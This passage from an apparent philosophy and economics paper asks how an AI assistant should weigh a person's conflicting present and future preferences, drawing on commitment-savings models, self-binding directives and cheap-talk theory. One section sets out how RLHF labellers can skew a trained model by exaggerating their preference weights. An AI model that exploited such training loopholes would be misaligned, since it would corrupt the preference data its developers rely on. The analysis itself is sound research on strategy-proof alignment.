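Burri (2022) raises a different objection in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*. Even with a common scale, the theory's only rational constraint on the weights is that they sum to one, so it can't tell a person what to choose until they have settled the weights in some other way. Doubling a self's weight has the same effect as doubling its numbers, so an Alice who can't exaggerate could argue for more weight instead. Burri doubts that any work in decision theory could do much better. Krügel and Uhl are more pessimistic about the scale, citing the economist Thomas Schelling,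 who thought that some selves differ so fundamentally that comparing or adding up their utilities seems impossible. If he was right, an assistant should ask only for rankings, which can be false without any common scale, as Nadia's was.

### Whether one person's selves can act strategically

Calling a misreport strategic also assumes that a self can have a strategy. In *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, Thoma (2017) examines a related idea, that a person's selves can make deals with each other. In her example, before a coffee break starts, she would rather watch one episode of a TV show than none, and none rather than two. After one episode, she would rather watch two than one, and one rather than none. If she foresees this, she will watch nothing, although she prefers one episode to none at both times.

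The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed that the selves could cooperate. The earlier self resolves to watch one episode, the later self keeps the resolution, and both do better than they would without it. Thoma argues that no account of the selves makes this work. If they are separate agents, the later one never agreed to anything. She compares the later self to a farmer who comes back from a break to find that his neighbour has harvested the rest of his field, hoping for help in return. The farmer promised nothing, so he isn't irrational if he doesn't help. If the selves are one agent, that agent has changed her mind, and her new preferences replace the old ones. Keeping the resolution would then be as strange as forcing help on a neighbour who no longer wanted it. The selves would have to be close enough for the later one to see the resolution as its own, but not so close that its wishes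 cancel the earlier one's, and Thoma doesn't see how both could be true.

Pettigrew's *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (2021) describes a more hopeful view, in which a person's selves are like artisans who each make a different part of the same clock. Because the selves identify with the group, they can rationally compromise. But a self that lies to the assistant to get its way is not acting as a member of the group.

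Krügel and Uhl think economists should take conflict between selves seriously and treat inconsistent choices as a strategic interaction between preferences that come and go. An earlier version of their paper, *The Behavioral Economics of Intrapersonal Conflict* (2021), quotes a story from Schelling's childhood. After seeing a film about an Antarctic expedition, he decided to toughen himself by sleeping with one blanket fewer. A warm boy made that decision at bedtime. A cold boy woke in the night, too cold to look for the blanket, and swore to put it back the next day, but the warm boy decided again at the next bedtime and always left it off. Krügel and Uhl also ran an experiment on getting up early, in which people's rested and unrested selves disagreed about the value of sleep, and they say the passage of time alone can't explain this.

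Thoma's argument is about cooperation, so it does not rule out strategic misreporting, which takes only one self with a wish, some idea of how the assistant decides and a chance to speak. If she is right, lying may be more likely, since selves that can't hold each other to a deal can't agree to report honestly either. Her suggestion that a person with new preferences has simply changed her mind is a stronger objection to calling the misreporting manipulation. If so, tonight's Alice isn't taking anything from anyone, because no other self's wishes should count.

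### Whether the present self has the right to decide

The best case for the present self starts from Thoma's view that instrumental rationality is about doing well by the ends a person has when she decides. Someone who doesn't care about her past or future preferences can therefore ignore them without being instrumentally irrational. Most people do care about their later selves to some extent, but that concern is already part of what they want now. So an assistant that gives next month's Alice extra weight is overruling tonight's Alice on something she has already considered. On this view, when she says 9 instead of 8, she only gets the burger she was entitled to all along.

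Thoma mentions a woman who made a well-informed decision to give birth without an epidural, then asks for one during labour. It would be cruel to average her wishes during labour with those she had a month earlier. Krügel and Uhl argue that outsiders are badly placed to say which preference is the real one. Economists who explain a change of mind by present bias usually side with the earlier plan, while those who explain it by a change of state, such as hunger, side with the later wish. The same behaviour often fits both explanations, so an adviser can justify almost any intervention by choosing between them. The 2021 version of their paper also borrows Schelling's idea that the impulsive self may be the only one who understands how good the indulgence is.

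The woman in labour is the one in pain, but often the present self benefits and a later self loses out. If Nadia spends her deposit on a trip, her future self goes without the house. Pettigrew objects to what he calls the tyranny of the current self, which would never let a person move towards a life she would come to value more. With his numbers, Aneri should join the police as long as her present self has less than 5/7 of the weight, but she never will if her present self decides alone.

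Later selves may also have better values. Burri imagines Fernanda, who would now like to spend part of her pension on quirky portraits but knows she will want to give the money to charity when she retires. Burri thinks it reasonable to give the retired Fernanda more weight because her values are morally better. Sebo (2014), in *Utilitarianism, Multiplicity, and Liberalism*, argues that utilitarians should tolerate disagreement within a person for the same reasons as disagreement between people, and shouldn't try to impose a single set of values on themselves. This tolerance protects future selves from the present one, but it also protects Alice tonight from a plan she made last month.

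Not every imaginable later self has a claim, however. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, considers someone who would prefer being single if they married and being married if they stayed single. He argues that how a person would feel about a life if they didn't lead it doesn't affect what is prudent for them. An assistant should therefore listen to the selves who will live with a decision, not to those who would have existed if the person had chosen differently.

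The present self's claim to decide seems strongest when the result falls mainly on itself, and weaker the more a later self has to bear. Even a strong claim doesn't justify a false report. Alice's right to decide about dinner doesn't make it true that she won't regret the burger. If she expects to regret it and says otherwise, she gives false evidence about her later self, who can't correct it yet. She could use the same right openly by telling the assistant to order the burger whatever next month's Alice would think. The assistant might still refuse, but it would understand the request, and its forecast of her future wishes would stay accurate.

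Thoma ends up doubting that people's preferences at the moment of temptation always express what they want. She suggests that someone about to watch a second episode may still have the goal of being temperate but be temporarily confused about it. If that is true of Alice, her wish tonight has less authority than it appears to, but she isn't lying about it.

### What a strategy-proof rule does for an honest mistake

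Suppose the assistant offers Alice a fixed menu for Saturday's lunch, which gives her no reason to lie. On Thursday night she is starving, so she honestly picks the pizza, but on Saturday she would rather have the salad. The rule has worked as designed, because a strategy-proof rule only removes the incentive to misreport the preference a self holds when it reports. It doesn't ensure that this preference is a good guide to what she will want on Saturday.

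Rewarding honesty may do little to prevent false reports of one's own wishes. Sayette and colleagues asked smokers how much money they would need to delay a cigarette for five more minutes at a later session, after at least twelve hours without nicotine. The payment scheme rewarded honest answers. Some smokers answered while craving a cigarette, and others after smoking as usual. At the later session, when everyone was craving one, all of them had a surprise chance to change their answers. Those who had first answered after smoking changed theirs more.

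Sayette and colleagues concluded that the satisfied smokers had underestimated how much they would want to smoke. Krügel and Uhl point out that these smokers did not predict their later urge significantly worse than the others did, so they may have foreseen the craving and disapproved of it. Either way, even with a reward for honesty, these smokers gave an answer they would not stand by once they wanted a cigarette.

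An assistant can reduce honest mistakes, for example by waiting until Saturday to ask Alice about Saturday's lunch, or at least until she has eaten. It should be careful about treating a wrong forecast as a lie. If it trusted Alice less each time she misjudged her appetite, it would be penalising her for having been hungry when it asked.

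## Overstating the strength of a present wish

Nadia now has a savings plan, and her assistant moves part of her salary into the deposit fund every month. This month she wants to drop the plan. Suppose the assistant scores how strongly each self feels from 0 to 10 and adds up the scores on each side. Her past self's wish to keep the plan scores 6, and the assistant expects her future self's wish to keep it to score 3. Her present self's wish to drop it is a 5. If she reports that honestly, the assistant keeps the plan, 9 to 5. If she reports 10 instead, it drops the plan, 10 to 9.

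If the scale had no maximum, Nadia could win any contest like this by naming a large enough number. A maximum of 10 protects the plan whenever the other selves' scores add up to 10 or more, and it limits how bad the result can be. A self whose true score is 5 can change the outcome by lying only when the opposing scores total between 5 and 10, so the lie loses at most 5 points of true strength. In Nadia's case the loss is 4 points.

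But the cap doesn't give her a reason to be honest, because a higher number can only help her. If she wants to drop the plan at all, 10 is her safest answer. Lowering the top of the scale to 8 would save the plan this month, but a wish that really was a 10 would then be outweighed by the same 9 points against it.

Nadia's past self also reported her wishes to the assistant, and had the same reason to say 10. If every self does this, and the assistant learns to forecast a 10 for the future self as well, the scores show only which side each self is on, and the rule becomes a majority vote. Suppose the past and future selves each want to keep the plan with a strength of 2, and present Nadia wants to drop it with a strength of 9 because her boiler has broken. The assistant drops the plan by 9 to 4 if the scores are honest, but keeps it by 20 to 10 if every score is 10.

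So the assistant can't ignore strength without sometimes leaving Nadia with no heating, and it can't take her word for it either. (It also needs a common scale for the three selves, with all the trouble that involves.)

### Urgency that only the present self can see

The closest formal model comes from economics. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2003), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, study a person who divides a fixed sum y between spending now, c, and spending later, k. Before the moment arrives, she doesn't know how badly she will need money now. When it arrives, she learns her urgency, θ, which averages 1 and which nobody else can see. The present self then wants to maximise

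θU(c) + βW(k)

where U and W turn money into satisfaction, with each extra pound adding less than the one before. The factor β, between 0 and 1, is her present bias. If β is 0.75, she counts satisfaction in the later period at three-quarters of what it would have counted for had she decided in advance. Her earlier self, judging the same choice from a distance, wants to maximise the average of

θU(c) + W(k).

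The two selves agree about θ. If the boiler breaks, Nadia's earlier self also wants her to spend more this month. They disagree only about β, but that is enough to make the present self's account of the boiler unreliable.

An assistant can share this second objective without siding with one particular earlier self. It reaches the same formula if it adds up how well Nadia does in each period, counting the present by its real urgency and giving the later period full weight. Amador and colleagues allow a reading of this kind, in which the correct standard for a person's welfare discounts the future less than she does. An assistant that weighs whole selves can also reach the formula. Present Nadia already counts the later period at β, so if her wishes count in full, a later self who cares only about k needs an extra weight of only 1 − β. When β is 0.75, that weight is 0.25, and a larger one would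 give the later period more than full weight.

The assistant asks how urgent things are and divides the money according to the answer. Let c(θ) and k(θ) be what it gives her if she reports θ. She has no reason to lie if, for every true urgency θ and every false one θ′,

θU(c(θ)) + βW(k(θ)) ≥ θU(c(θ′)) + βW(k(θ′)).

The left side is what she gets from telling the truth, judged by her present wishes, and the right side is what she gets from lying. Among the divisions that pass this test, the assistant must find the one that is best by the earlier self's standard. Amador and colleagues don't let the assistant pay her extra for a modest claim or carry money over from a calm month to an urgent one, so it can only limit her choices. If it could see the boiler for itself, it could base the division on what it saw, and the difficulty would disappear.

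### Two levels of urgency

Suppose half of all months are calm, with a θ of 0.8, and half are urgent, with a θ of 1.2. Let both U and W be the natural logarithm. The earlier self then wants to spend a share θ/(1 + θ) of the money now, which is 4/9 (44.4%) in a calm month and 6/11 (54.5%) in an urgent one. Present Nadia, left to herself, would spend a share θ/(θ + β).

Whether she reports honestly depends on β. In an urgent month she has no reason to claim that it's calm, so the danger is a calm month that she calls urgent. The lie would raise her spending now from 4/9 to 6/11 and cut her spending later from 5/9 to 5/11. She is indifferent between lying and telling the truth when

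β = 0.8 × ln(27/22) / ln(11/9) ≈ 0.816.

If β is higher than this, she cares enough about the future to report honestly, and the assistant can give the earlier self's ideal answer to each claim.

If β is lower, she would call every month urgent. Amador and colleagues prove that the best response then depends on whether β is above or below the ratio of the two urgencies, here 0.8/1.2 ≈ 0.667. Above it, the assistant should treat the two claims differently, but it has to let her spend more now in both cases than the earlier self would like. Below it, the assistant should give both claims the same answer, which with these numbers is half the money now and half later.

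| Present bias β | Share spent now after a calm claim | Share spent now after an urgent claim | What she would spend if free (calm, urgent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 44.4% | 54.5% | 47.1%, 57.1% |
| 0.75 | 46.8% | 56.4% | 51.6%, 61.5% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 50% | 57.1%, 66.7% |

At a β of 0.75, the extra 2.4 points after a calm claim make the truth more attractive. The extra 1.9 points after an urgent claim make the lie less attractive, because 56.4% is more than even present Nadia wants to spend in a calm month. She would most like to spend 51.6%.

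That also explains why the method stops working at β = 0.667. With that β, a calm Nadia wants to spend 54.5% now, exactly what her earlier self would choose for an urgent month. If β is lower still, she wants to spend more than that. To avoid tempting her to claim urgency in calm months, the assistant would then have to respond to urgent claims by giving her even more than she wants when calm, which her earlier self would reject even with a broken boiler.

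The lower threshold is the ratio of the two urgencies for any utility function. The upper threshold depends on the utility function, but only slightly here. A chart by Amador and colleagues uses the same two urgencies with a utility function whose returns diminish faster than the logarithm's, and its upper threshold is also about 0.816.

The stakes in this example are small. At a β of 0.75, letting Nadia spend as she likes is as bad, by her earlier self's standard, as losing 1% of the money. Giving the same answer whatever she claims costs 0.5%, and the best rule costs about 0.1%. The choice matters more with a stronger bias. At a β of 0.5, letting her decide costs almost 6%, while giving the same answer whatever she claims still costs 0.5%.

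### Every high claim gets the same answer

When urgency θ can take any value in a range, rather than only two values, Amador and colleagues prove that the best rule gives the same answer to every claim above some level. Dividing the present self's objective by β shows why. It leaves (θ/β)U(c) + W(k), so a present self with urgency θ wants exactly what the earlier self would want if the urgency were θ/β. For example, if the highest urgency that ever occurs is 1.5 and β is 0.75, a self with a θ of 0.9 behaves like an unbiased person with an urgency of 1.2, which can occur. Amador and colleagues write that such selves "can make a case for their preferences". A self with a θ of 1.3 behaves like an unbiased person with an urgency of 1.73, which never occurs.

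Selves above 1.125, which is 0.75 × 1.5, can't justify what they want at all. Giving a 1.4 more than a 1.3 would mean giving more to people who are already getting too much, so the rule should treat them alike. The best cut-off is lower still, at the level θp where

θp/β = the average urgency of everyone at or above θp.

A person at the cut-off spends what an unbiased person would spend if their urgency equalled the average urgency at or above the cut-off, and everyone above the cut-off spends the same amount. If Nadia's urgency is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, and β is 0.75, the cut-off is 0.9. This is because the average urgency between 0.9 and 1.5 is 1.2, which equals 0.9/0.75. With logarithmic utility, she can then spend up to 1.2/2.2, or 54.5%, of the money now.

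The assistant doesn't need to ask Nadia how urgent her wishes are. It can let her choose freely as long as she saves at least 45.5%. If her urgency is below 0.9, she saves more than the minimum, and if it is above 0.9, she saves exactly the minimum, however urgent her wish is. Amador and colleagues call this a minimum-savings rule and point out that most pension systems impose something like it. Nadia could also set it up without an assistant by putting that part of her salary into an account she can't touch until later.

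The limit tightens as the bias gets stronger. With £1,000 to divide each month:

| Present bias β | Urgency above which all claims get the same answer | Share of months at the limit | Most she can spend now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.23 | 27% | £577 |
| 0.75 | 0.90 | 60% | £545 |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 86% | £517 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 100% | £500 |

The rule is a compromise even where it works best. When β is 0.75, she should get £600 now in a month with an urgency of 1.5, but she gets £545. In a month with an urgency of 0.5, she should get £333, but she takes £400 because the rule doesn't restrain her below the limit.

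When urgency has an upper limit, the best rule always includes some minimum on saving. That minimum can be the whole rule only if higher urgencies do not become rarer too quickly towards the cut-off. If they do, the assistant can improve the rule by also removing some options in the middle. Nadia would then have to choose between, say, £400 and £480, and in most of the affected months she would choose £400.

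The upper limit on urgency matters a good deal. Amador and colleagues consider a Pareto distribution, which is standard for quantities whose extreme values are rare but have no maximum. With a β of 0.75, if months twice as urgent are more than 16 times rarer, the assistant should give every claim the same answer. If they are less than 16 times rarer, it should set no limit, because real emergencies are common enough that any limit would do too much harm. Nobody knows which case applies to a given person.

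### A limit on yielding to claimed urgency

The model suggests that an assistant should set a fixed limit on how far it will depart from a plan, and let the person depart that far without having to argue for it. Describing her need more dramatically shouldn't get her past the limit unless the assistant has evidence of the need besides her word.

Applying the model to an assistant is fair because Amador and colleagues also apply it to disagreements between two people. In one case, a child divides time between schooling and leisure, and a parent or government gives schooling more weight than the child does. Only the child knows how much leisure it needs that day. Under the same condition on urgency, the best rule is to require a minimum amount of schooling.

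Money can be divided in different proportions, but many requests to an assistant call for a yes or a no. For example, Nadia might ask it to skip this month's transfer. The following extension of the model to such requests is an inference. Suppose the later loss from skipping is r times the present benefit in an average month. Her earlier self wants her to skip when the urgency θ is above r, while her present self wants to skip when θ is above βr. If the assistant has only her report to go on, it can either refuse or let her choose. Letting her choose is better if θ averages more than r over the months in which she would skip.

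With the same spread of urgencies and a β of 0.75, that is true as long as r is below 1.2. The assistant should let her skip a transfer that she can make up cheaply later, and hold her to one if skipping it would lose her, for example, a large bonus from the bank, regardless of how badly she says she needs the money. This means it will refuse her in some months when skipping would be right. If r is 1.3, an urgency of 1.5 justifies skipping, but the assistant would still refuse.

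In the model, the earlier self knows everything except θ, including how much the later period matters. Nadia's assistant has to forecast this, so she could stay within the limit on urgency and argue that the trip won't leave her much worse off later. Amador and colleagues extend the result to any finite number of periods, but only if each period's urgency is independent of the last. That may hold for a broken boiler, which lasts one month, but not for an illness, which may last for years.

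The assistant would also need to know β. Amador and colleagues show that the best rule still includes a minimum on saving when the strength of temptation varies unpredictably, and when people can resist temptation with effort. But the right minimum still depends on how strong the bias usually is, and on treating the bias as something to correct. Anyone who thinks the present self is entitled to favour the present should set β to 1, which leaves no bias for the rule to correct.

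### Exaggeration when an AI learns from several people

Computer scientists have studied the same problem for groups of people who train one AI system. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people called labellers compare pairs of a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Labellers don't state how strong their preferences are, but their choices still indicate it. Researchers usually assume that the more a person prefers one answer to another, the more likely they are to pick it. On the usual formula, someone who values one answer 1 point above the other picks it 73% of the time, and at 3 points they pick it 95% of the time. A labeller can therefore exaggerate by choosing more consistently than their real preferences would lead them to. If an assistant learns from Alice's choices, she could exaggerate in the same way by never picking the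 salad.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a labeller can gain by lying under two recent methods for learning from people who disagree. They assume that each labeller values an answer by adding up its features, each multiplied by a personal weight. One method picks the answer with the highest total value across labellers. Suppose the first labeller cares only about feature x and the second only about feature y, both with a weight of 1. Answer A has 1/2 of each feature, and answer B has 3/4 of x and no y. A wins by 1 to 0.75. If the first labeller pretends to dislike y as much as he likes x, A's total falls to 0.5 and B wins, which is worth 0.75 to him instead of 0.5.

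The other method picks the answer whose least satisfied labeller is best off. The same lie works on it if the second labeller gives both features a weight of 1/2. With honest reports, A is worth 0.5 to each labeller and B is worth 0.375 to the second, so A wins. After the lie, A seems worth nothing to the first labeller, and B wins again.

The damage can be much worse. Suppose there are five labellers, with features and weights scaled so that no weight can exceed 10. Four care only about accuracy, each with a weight of 2.5, and the fifth cares a little about humour. Answer A is almost perfectly accurate and has no other features, so its total is 9.999. Answer B has 0.01 of humour and a lot of rhyme, which nobody cares about, so its true total is 0.01. The fifth labeller can't make B win by exaggerating his taste for humour, because B has too little of it. He instead claims to care about rhyme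 with a weight of 10, which raises B's total to 9.9995. B wins, so the group gets a true total of 0.01 instead of 9.999, and the fifth labeller gains 0.01.

As with Nadia's scale, the limit of 10 didn't prevent this, because the four honest labellers used a combined total of only 10. If each had used the full 10, he couldn't have outweighed them by lying. The example also suggests a trick for Alice. If the assistant has learned to discount her claims of hunger, she could say it matters enormously that dinner comes from a place on her street, where the only option is a burger bar.

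Kleine Buening and colleagues then use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to show that, with k labellers, any strategy-proof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total value in the worst case. For example, if one labeller dictates the answer, he may choose one worth 1 to him and next to nothing to the others, when another answer would have been worth nearly 1 to all k of them. With five labellers, his choice yields about a fifth of the best possible total.

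### The median as a remedy

Kleine Buening and colleagues' own method, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), avoids this result by assuming more about the problem. It estimates each labeller's weights from their comparisons, along with a range of other weights that would fit the data nearly as well. For each feature, it then takes the median weight across labellers. Since the estimates are uncertain, it scores each possible behaviour of the AI using the least favourable medians within those ranges and picks the behaviour that scores highest.

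Nadia's first example shows why a median resists exaggeration. If wanting to keep the plan counts as positive, the three scores are 6, 3 and −5, and the median is 3. When she changes −5 to −10, the median is still 3, and the plan stays. But the median is just as insensitive to the strength of her present wish when she reports it honestly. With the broken boiler, the scores are 2, 2 and −9, so the median is 2 and she gets no money for the repair.

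Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that if labellers could state their weights directly, nobody could gain by lying. When the weights are estimated from comparisons, the protection is only approximate, because estimation errors can give a median the wrong sign and a labeller might gain a little by exaggerating to prevent that. The bound on this gain is proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n the number of comparisons each labeller makes, so four times as many comparisons halve it. The bound is looser if the comparisons cover the AI's possible behaviours poorly.

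The remedy can fall short of the best total, and the bound on this shortfall has two parts. The first shrinks like √(d/k) as the number of labellers k grows, since the median of a large group tends to be close to its average. The second shrinks with the number of samples n but grows with k, because taking medians over uncertain estimates multiplies the error. Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that the method approaches the best outcome as both labellers and samples increase.

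Nadia has only three selves, so the first part of the bound never gets small, however much data the assistant collects. The proof also treats labellers' weights as random draws from one population, but Nadia's selves influence each other, and her future self can't label anything yet.

A bigger obstacle is the method's assumption that the AI can adjust every feature independently, so that more of one never means less of another. This assumption makes the median safe, because the AI then only needs to know whether the median weight on each feature is positive or negative. But every pound Nadia spends on a trip is a pound less for the deposit. Her selves mostly disagree about trade-offs like this, which the strategy-proofness proof doesn't cover.

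### What it costs to ignore strength

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption. They still assume that people value answers by adding up weighted features, but they settle each question by a vote that counts which side each person is on and ignores how strongly they feel. They prove that nobody can gain by lying under any such rule if a vote for a side never hurts that side. One such rule picks a person at random for each question and does what that person wants.

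They also find that the simplest form of RLHF, which pools all the comparisons without recording who made them, comes close to one of these rules. If each labeller always picks the answer they prefer, and the training questions resemble those the model later faces, it amounts to a vote on each question. The vote doesn't take into account how strongly labellers feel, so they can't influence it by exaggerating. This doesn't contradict Kleine Buening and colleagues, whose examples concern methods that estimate and use how strongly each person feels.

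Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that picking people at random can do arbitrarily badly when one person or a small group cares intensely and a large majority mildly prefers the opposite. They then tested the random rule on real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model answers. The rule lost only a limited part of the best possible total, because this lopsided pattern didn't occur in these data.

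A conflict between one strong wish and several mild ones seems much more likely to occur within one person. The people in those datasets were mostly judging what should happen to others, whereas temptation and emergencies create this conflict between a person's present self and their other selves. A vote that ignored the strength of each wish would refuse an epidural to a woman in labour if most of her other selves mildly opposed it, however much pain she was in.

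## Disowning future objections in advance

Alice can also get her way without exaggerating. Next month's Alice influences tonight's dinner only through the assistant's forecast of what she will want, so tonight's Alice can give an honest rating and try to change the forecast instead. She disowns a later objection by telling the assistant in advance that it shouldn't count. She can falsely predict that she'll be pleased ("I'll be glad I had it"), discredit her later self ("if I complain next month, that will be the guilt talking") or give an order ("whatever I say about this later, ignore it").

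In the dinner example, the three selves had weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and tonight's Alice honestly rated the burger at 8. Each kind of disowning gets it for her:

| What Alice says about next month's self | What the assistant does | Burger | Salad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Expects her to rate the burger 2 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| She'll be glad of the burger | Expects her to rate it 7 | 6.1 | 4.8 |
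| Her complaints will only be guilt | Halves her weight | 5.1 | 4.4 |
| Ignore her | Takes away all her weight | 5.7 | 3.9 |

When the assistant lowers one self's weight, it raises the others in proportion, so the weights still sum to 1. The assistant needs little persuasion, because it chooses the burger as soon as it expects next month's Alice to rate it above about 2.7.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't cover this kind of manipulation, because it assumes that voters can misreport only their own rankings. If Alice's present and future selves are treated as separate voters, her false forecast misreports her future self's ranking. Discrediting her future objections and telling the assistant to ignore them excludes that self from the vote. In an election, people would call these acts fraud rather than tactical voting.

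A rule can be strategy-proof and still let a present self gain by disowning its future objections. Suppose Nadia's assistant decides whether to keep her savings plan by a majority vote of her past, present and future selves. Her past and future selves want to keep it, and her present self wants to drop it. With only two options, no self can gain by voting falsely, so her present self loses 2–1. If she gets the assistant to ignore her future self, the vote is 1–1, and she wins if ties go to the present self. If she convinces it that her future self will also want to drop the plan, she wins 2–1. Removing a self can also change the result when the assistant follows the median of the selves' wishes.

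The three kinds of disowning aren't equally easy to catch. If Alice forecasts that she'll be glad she ate the burger, the assistant can check next month whether she is. But if she says of her later complaints "that will be the guilt talking", no complaint can count against her claim, because she predicted it. An order makes no claim that could turn out false. An assistant that checked only forecasts would teach people to discredit their later selves or give orders instead.

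### Binding oneself in good faith

When Alice asked the assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food, she was also disowning a later self. She could have sincerely added that any such request would come from a craving and not from what she really wanted. She was binding herself, that is, honestly arranging in advance for a later change of mind to have no effect.

The classic case is Ulysses, who wants to hear the Sirens although their singing lures sailors to their deaths. His crew block their ears with wax and tie him to the mast, and he orders them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. Few people would accuse him of cheating his later self. Schelling (1980), in *The Intimate Contest for Self-Command*, cites Homer's passage before discussing everyday cases, such as giving up smoking. He is sure that more people quit at New Year than on any other day, but notes that relapses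 are also common in January.

Two years later, Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, described how such cases differ from ordinary planning. Someone who expects to want to watch a late film on television usually makes sure their hotel room has a TV, because their present wish about the evening is their best forecast of what they will want then. Schelling asks for a room without one, and would even pay extra for it, because he knows he will want to watch the film and wants now to prevent it. People normally want their later preferences to decide later matters, so someone who disowns a later self is asking for an exception.

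Schelling then asks how a helper should choose between the two selves. Often the choice seems easy. When a drunk friend asks for his car keys, most people feel they owe more to the sober friend who earlier asked them to keep the keys. A man freezing to death in the woods feels drowsy and wants to be left alone, and nobody should obey him. In an old film of *Moby Dick*, sailors hold Captain Ahab down while a blacksmith cauterises the stump of his leg. Ahab fully understands the stakes and pleads with them to stop, but afterwards shows no sign of resenting what they did.

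Schelling also describes harder cases, such as a daughter who starves herself to be thin and whose mother rightly fears her self-control. He thinks some attempts to quit smoking are so likely to fail that giving in may be better than trying repeatedly. He also distrusts his own judgment about the person who won't get out of bed, because he writes only when he is awake and "the self that might prefer bed goes unrepresented".

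The philosopher Derek Parfit invented a case in which a person uses nearly every kind of disowning at once. A young nineteenth-century Russian will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks for it. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of him as having ceased to exist, and of the man who asks as his "corrupted later self". When he asks years later, she refuses, because she made her promise to the young man and only he could release her from it. Parfit approved of her refusal. He had suggested earlier, in *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), that how we understand a person's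 identity over time bears on what morality requires.

Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that Parfit is inconsistent. If the older husband is a different self who can't release the wife from her promise to the younger one, then the younger one can't give away the older one's land. One self's promise can't bind another, so the later self gets the estates. The same objection applies to Alice. If next month's Alice is enough of a stranger that tonight's Alice can dismiss her complaints, she is also enough of a stranger that tonight's Alice shouldn't harm her health.

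Beck also points out that the wife has had twenty years to change, and if she has changed as much as her husband, she is no longer the person who promised. The same doubt applies to an assistant whose developer has replaced the underlying model several times. If the husband and wife have each changed only partly, she keeps some of her obligation and he keeps some of his right to cancel it. Beck says we can only guess whether these balance out.

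### Self-binding in psychiatry

Some people with severe mental illness write self-binding directives, which tell clinicians to overrule them if they refuse treatment during a future episode. Dutch law has provided for such directives since 2008, according to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023).

For *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (2021), Gergel, Das and colleagues ran an online survey, which the charity Bipolar UK sent to its mailing list. Of the 932 people who took part and said they had a bipolar diagnosis, 719 (77%) thought a self-binding statement was definitely or probably a good idea, 120 (13%) were neutral, 90 (10%) were against and three didn't answer the question.

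The researchers analysed 565 written explanations. Of the 463 supporters in this group, 411 (89%) gave as a reason that their thinking becomes distorted when they are ill. Many had learned this from earlier episodes. One supporter wrote that they already let staff detain them if necessary, and added, "It gives back the power to me." Of the 65 opponents, 26 (40%) said that their thinking in a crisis can still be valid. One described mania as a happy and productive state, and expected a psychiatrist to press them to agree in advance to treatment for it.

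The result shows that many people sincerely want someone to overrule a later self, but it is weaker evidence of how common that wish is. Only about 5.6% of the 20,134 people on the charity's mailing list completed the survey or a parallel one for carers, and the question began by saying that some people think self-binding is a good idea. Most respondents were presumably well when they answered, so Schelling's worry about the self in bed applies here too.

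A directive of this kind also depends on facts outside its text. According to Gergel and colleagues, the main difficulty is making sure that, when clinicians act on it, the person really has lost the capacity to decide. Some respondents asked how anyone would know that the person was well when they wrote the directive, or that someone hadn't befriended them for their money.

### When saying it costs nothing

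An assistant often has only a person's words to go on, and people can disown future objections honestly or dishonestly in the same words. Economists call talk cheap when it can affect what people get only through how the listener responds. In *Cheap Talk* (1996), Farrell and Rabin explain when such talk can carry information. In their example, a firm wants to give Sally a demanding job if her ability is high and an easy one if it is low. If Sally would be bored or overwhelmed in the wrong job, she tells the truth, and the firm can believe her. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, perhaps because it pays better, she will always claim high ability, so the firm learns nothing from her claim.

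A request to ignore a later self is like Sally's claim when the demanding job pays better. Suppose that, of every 100 people who would like the assistant to ignore a later objection, 30 are honestly binding themselves. The other 70 just want their way tonight and expect the later objection to be justified. If the assistant honours every such request, all 100 people will make it, so

chance that a request is honest = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1) = 0.3.

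The assistant knew that much before anyone spoke. If it honours only requests that include a particular phrase, such as "I've thought about this carefully", the other 70 people will learn to use it.

Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, states the general result that if the speaker wants the listener to take the same one of two actions whatever the truth is, no equilibrium exists in which messages carry information. (In an equilibrium, neither side could do better by changing its own behaviour.) If one message worked better than another, everyone would send it. Unlike the listener in these models, an assistant can commit to a rule in advance. Wolitzky notes that commitment generally makes more outcomes possible, but it doesn't help here because any rule that depends only on the words gives the 30 and the 70 the same best thing to say.

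The assistant can't tell the honest requests from the dishonest ones, so it has to treat them all the same way. If honouring an honest request does good G and honouring a dishonest one does harm H, it should honour them all when 0.3G is greater than 0.7H, meaning G is more than about 2.3 times H. This condition could easily hold for requests to withhold someone's car keys but not for requests about dinner. When it doesn't hold, the assistant has to refuse the 30 honest people too.

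People may be more honest than this, since Farrell and Rabin remark that people don't seem to lie as much as game theory suggests they should. If half of the 70 are unwilling to make a dishonest request, the assistant receives 65 requests, of which 30 are honest, or 46%, up from 30%. But this improvement lasts only as long as people keep their scruples, and those without scruples always get what they ask for.

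An assistant can't reliably identify a strategic request to ignore future objections by checking whether the person benefits immediately. This test would separate Ulysses, who asks only to be tied up, from Alice, who wants next month's complaints ignored so that she can have a burger now. But once the assistant trusts orders that bring no immediate benefit, Alice can give hers in the afternoon, before she mentions dinner. The test would also wrongly flag some honest people, such as someone afraid of flying who asks the assistant to book a ticket and ignore their panic the night before the flight.

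### Questions that get better answers

Talk is more useful when the speaker's wishes depend at least partly on the truth. Farrell and Rabin describe a model by Crawford and Sobel in which Sally wants the firm to think her somewhat more able than she is, but not so able that she ends up in a job she can't handle. The firm can't believe exact claims but can learn something from vague ones.

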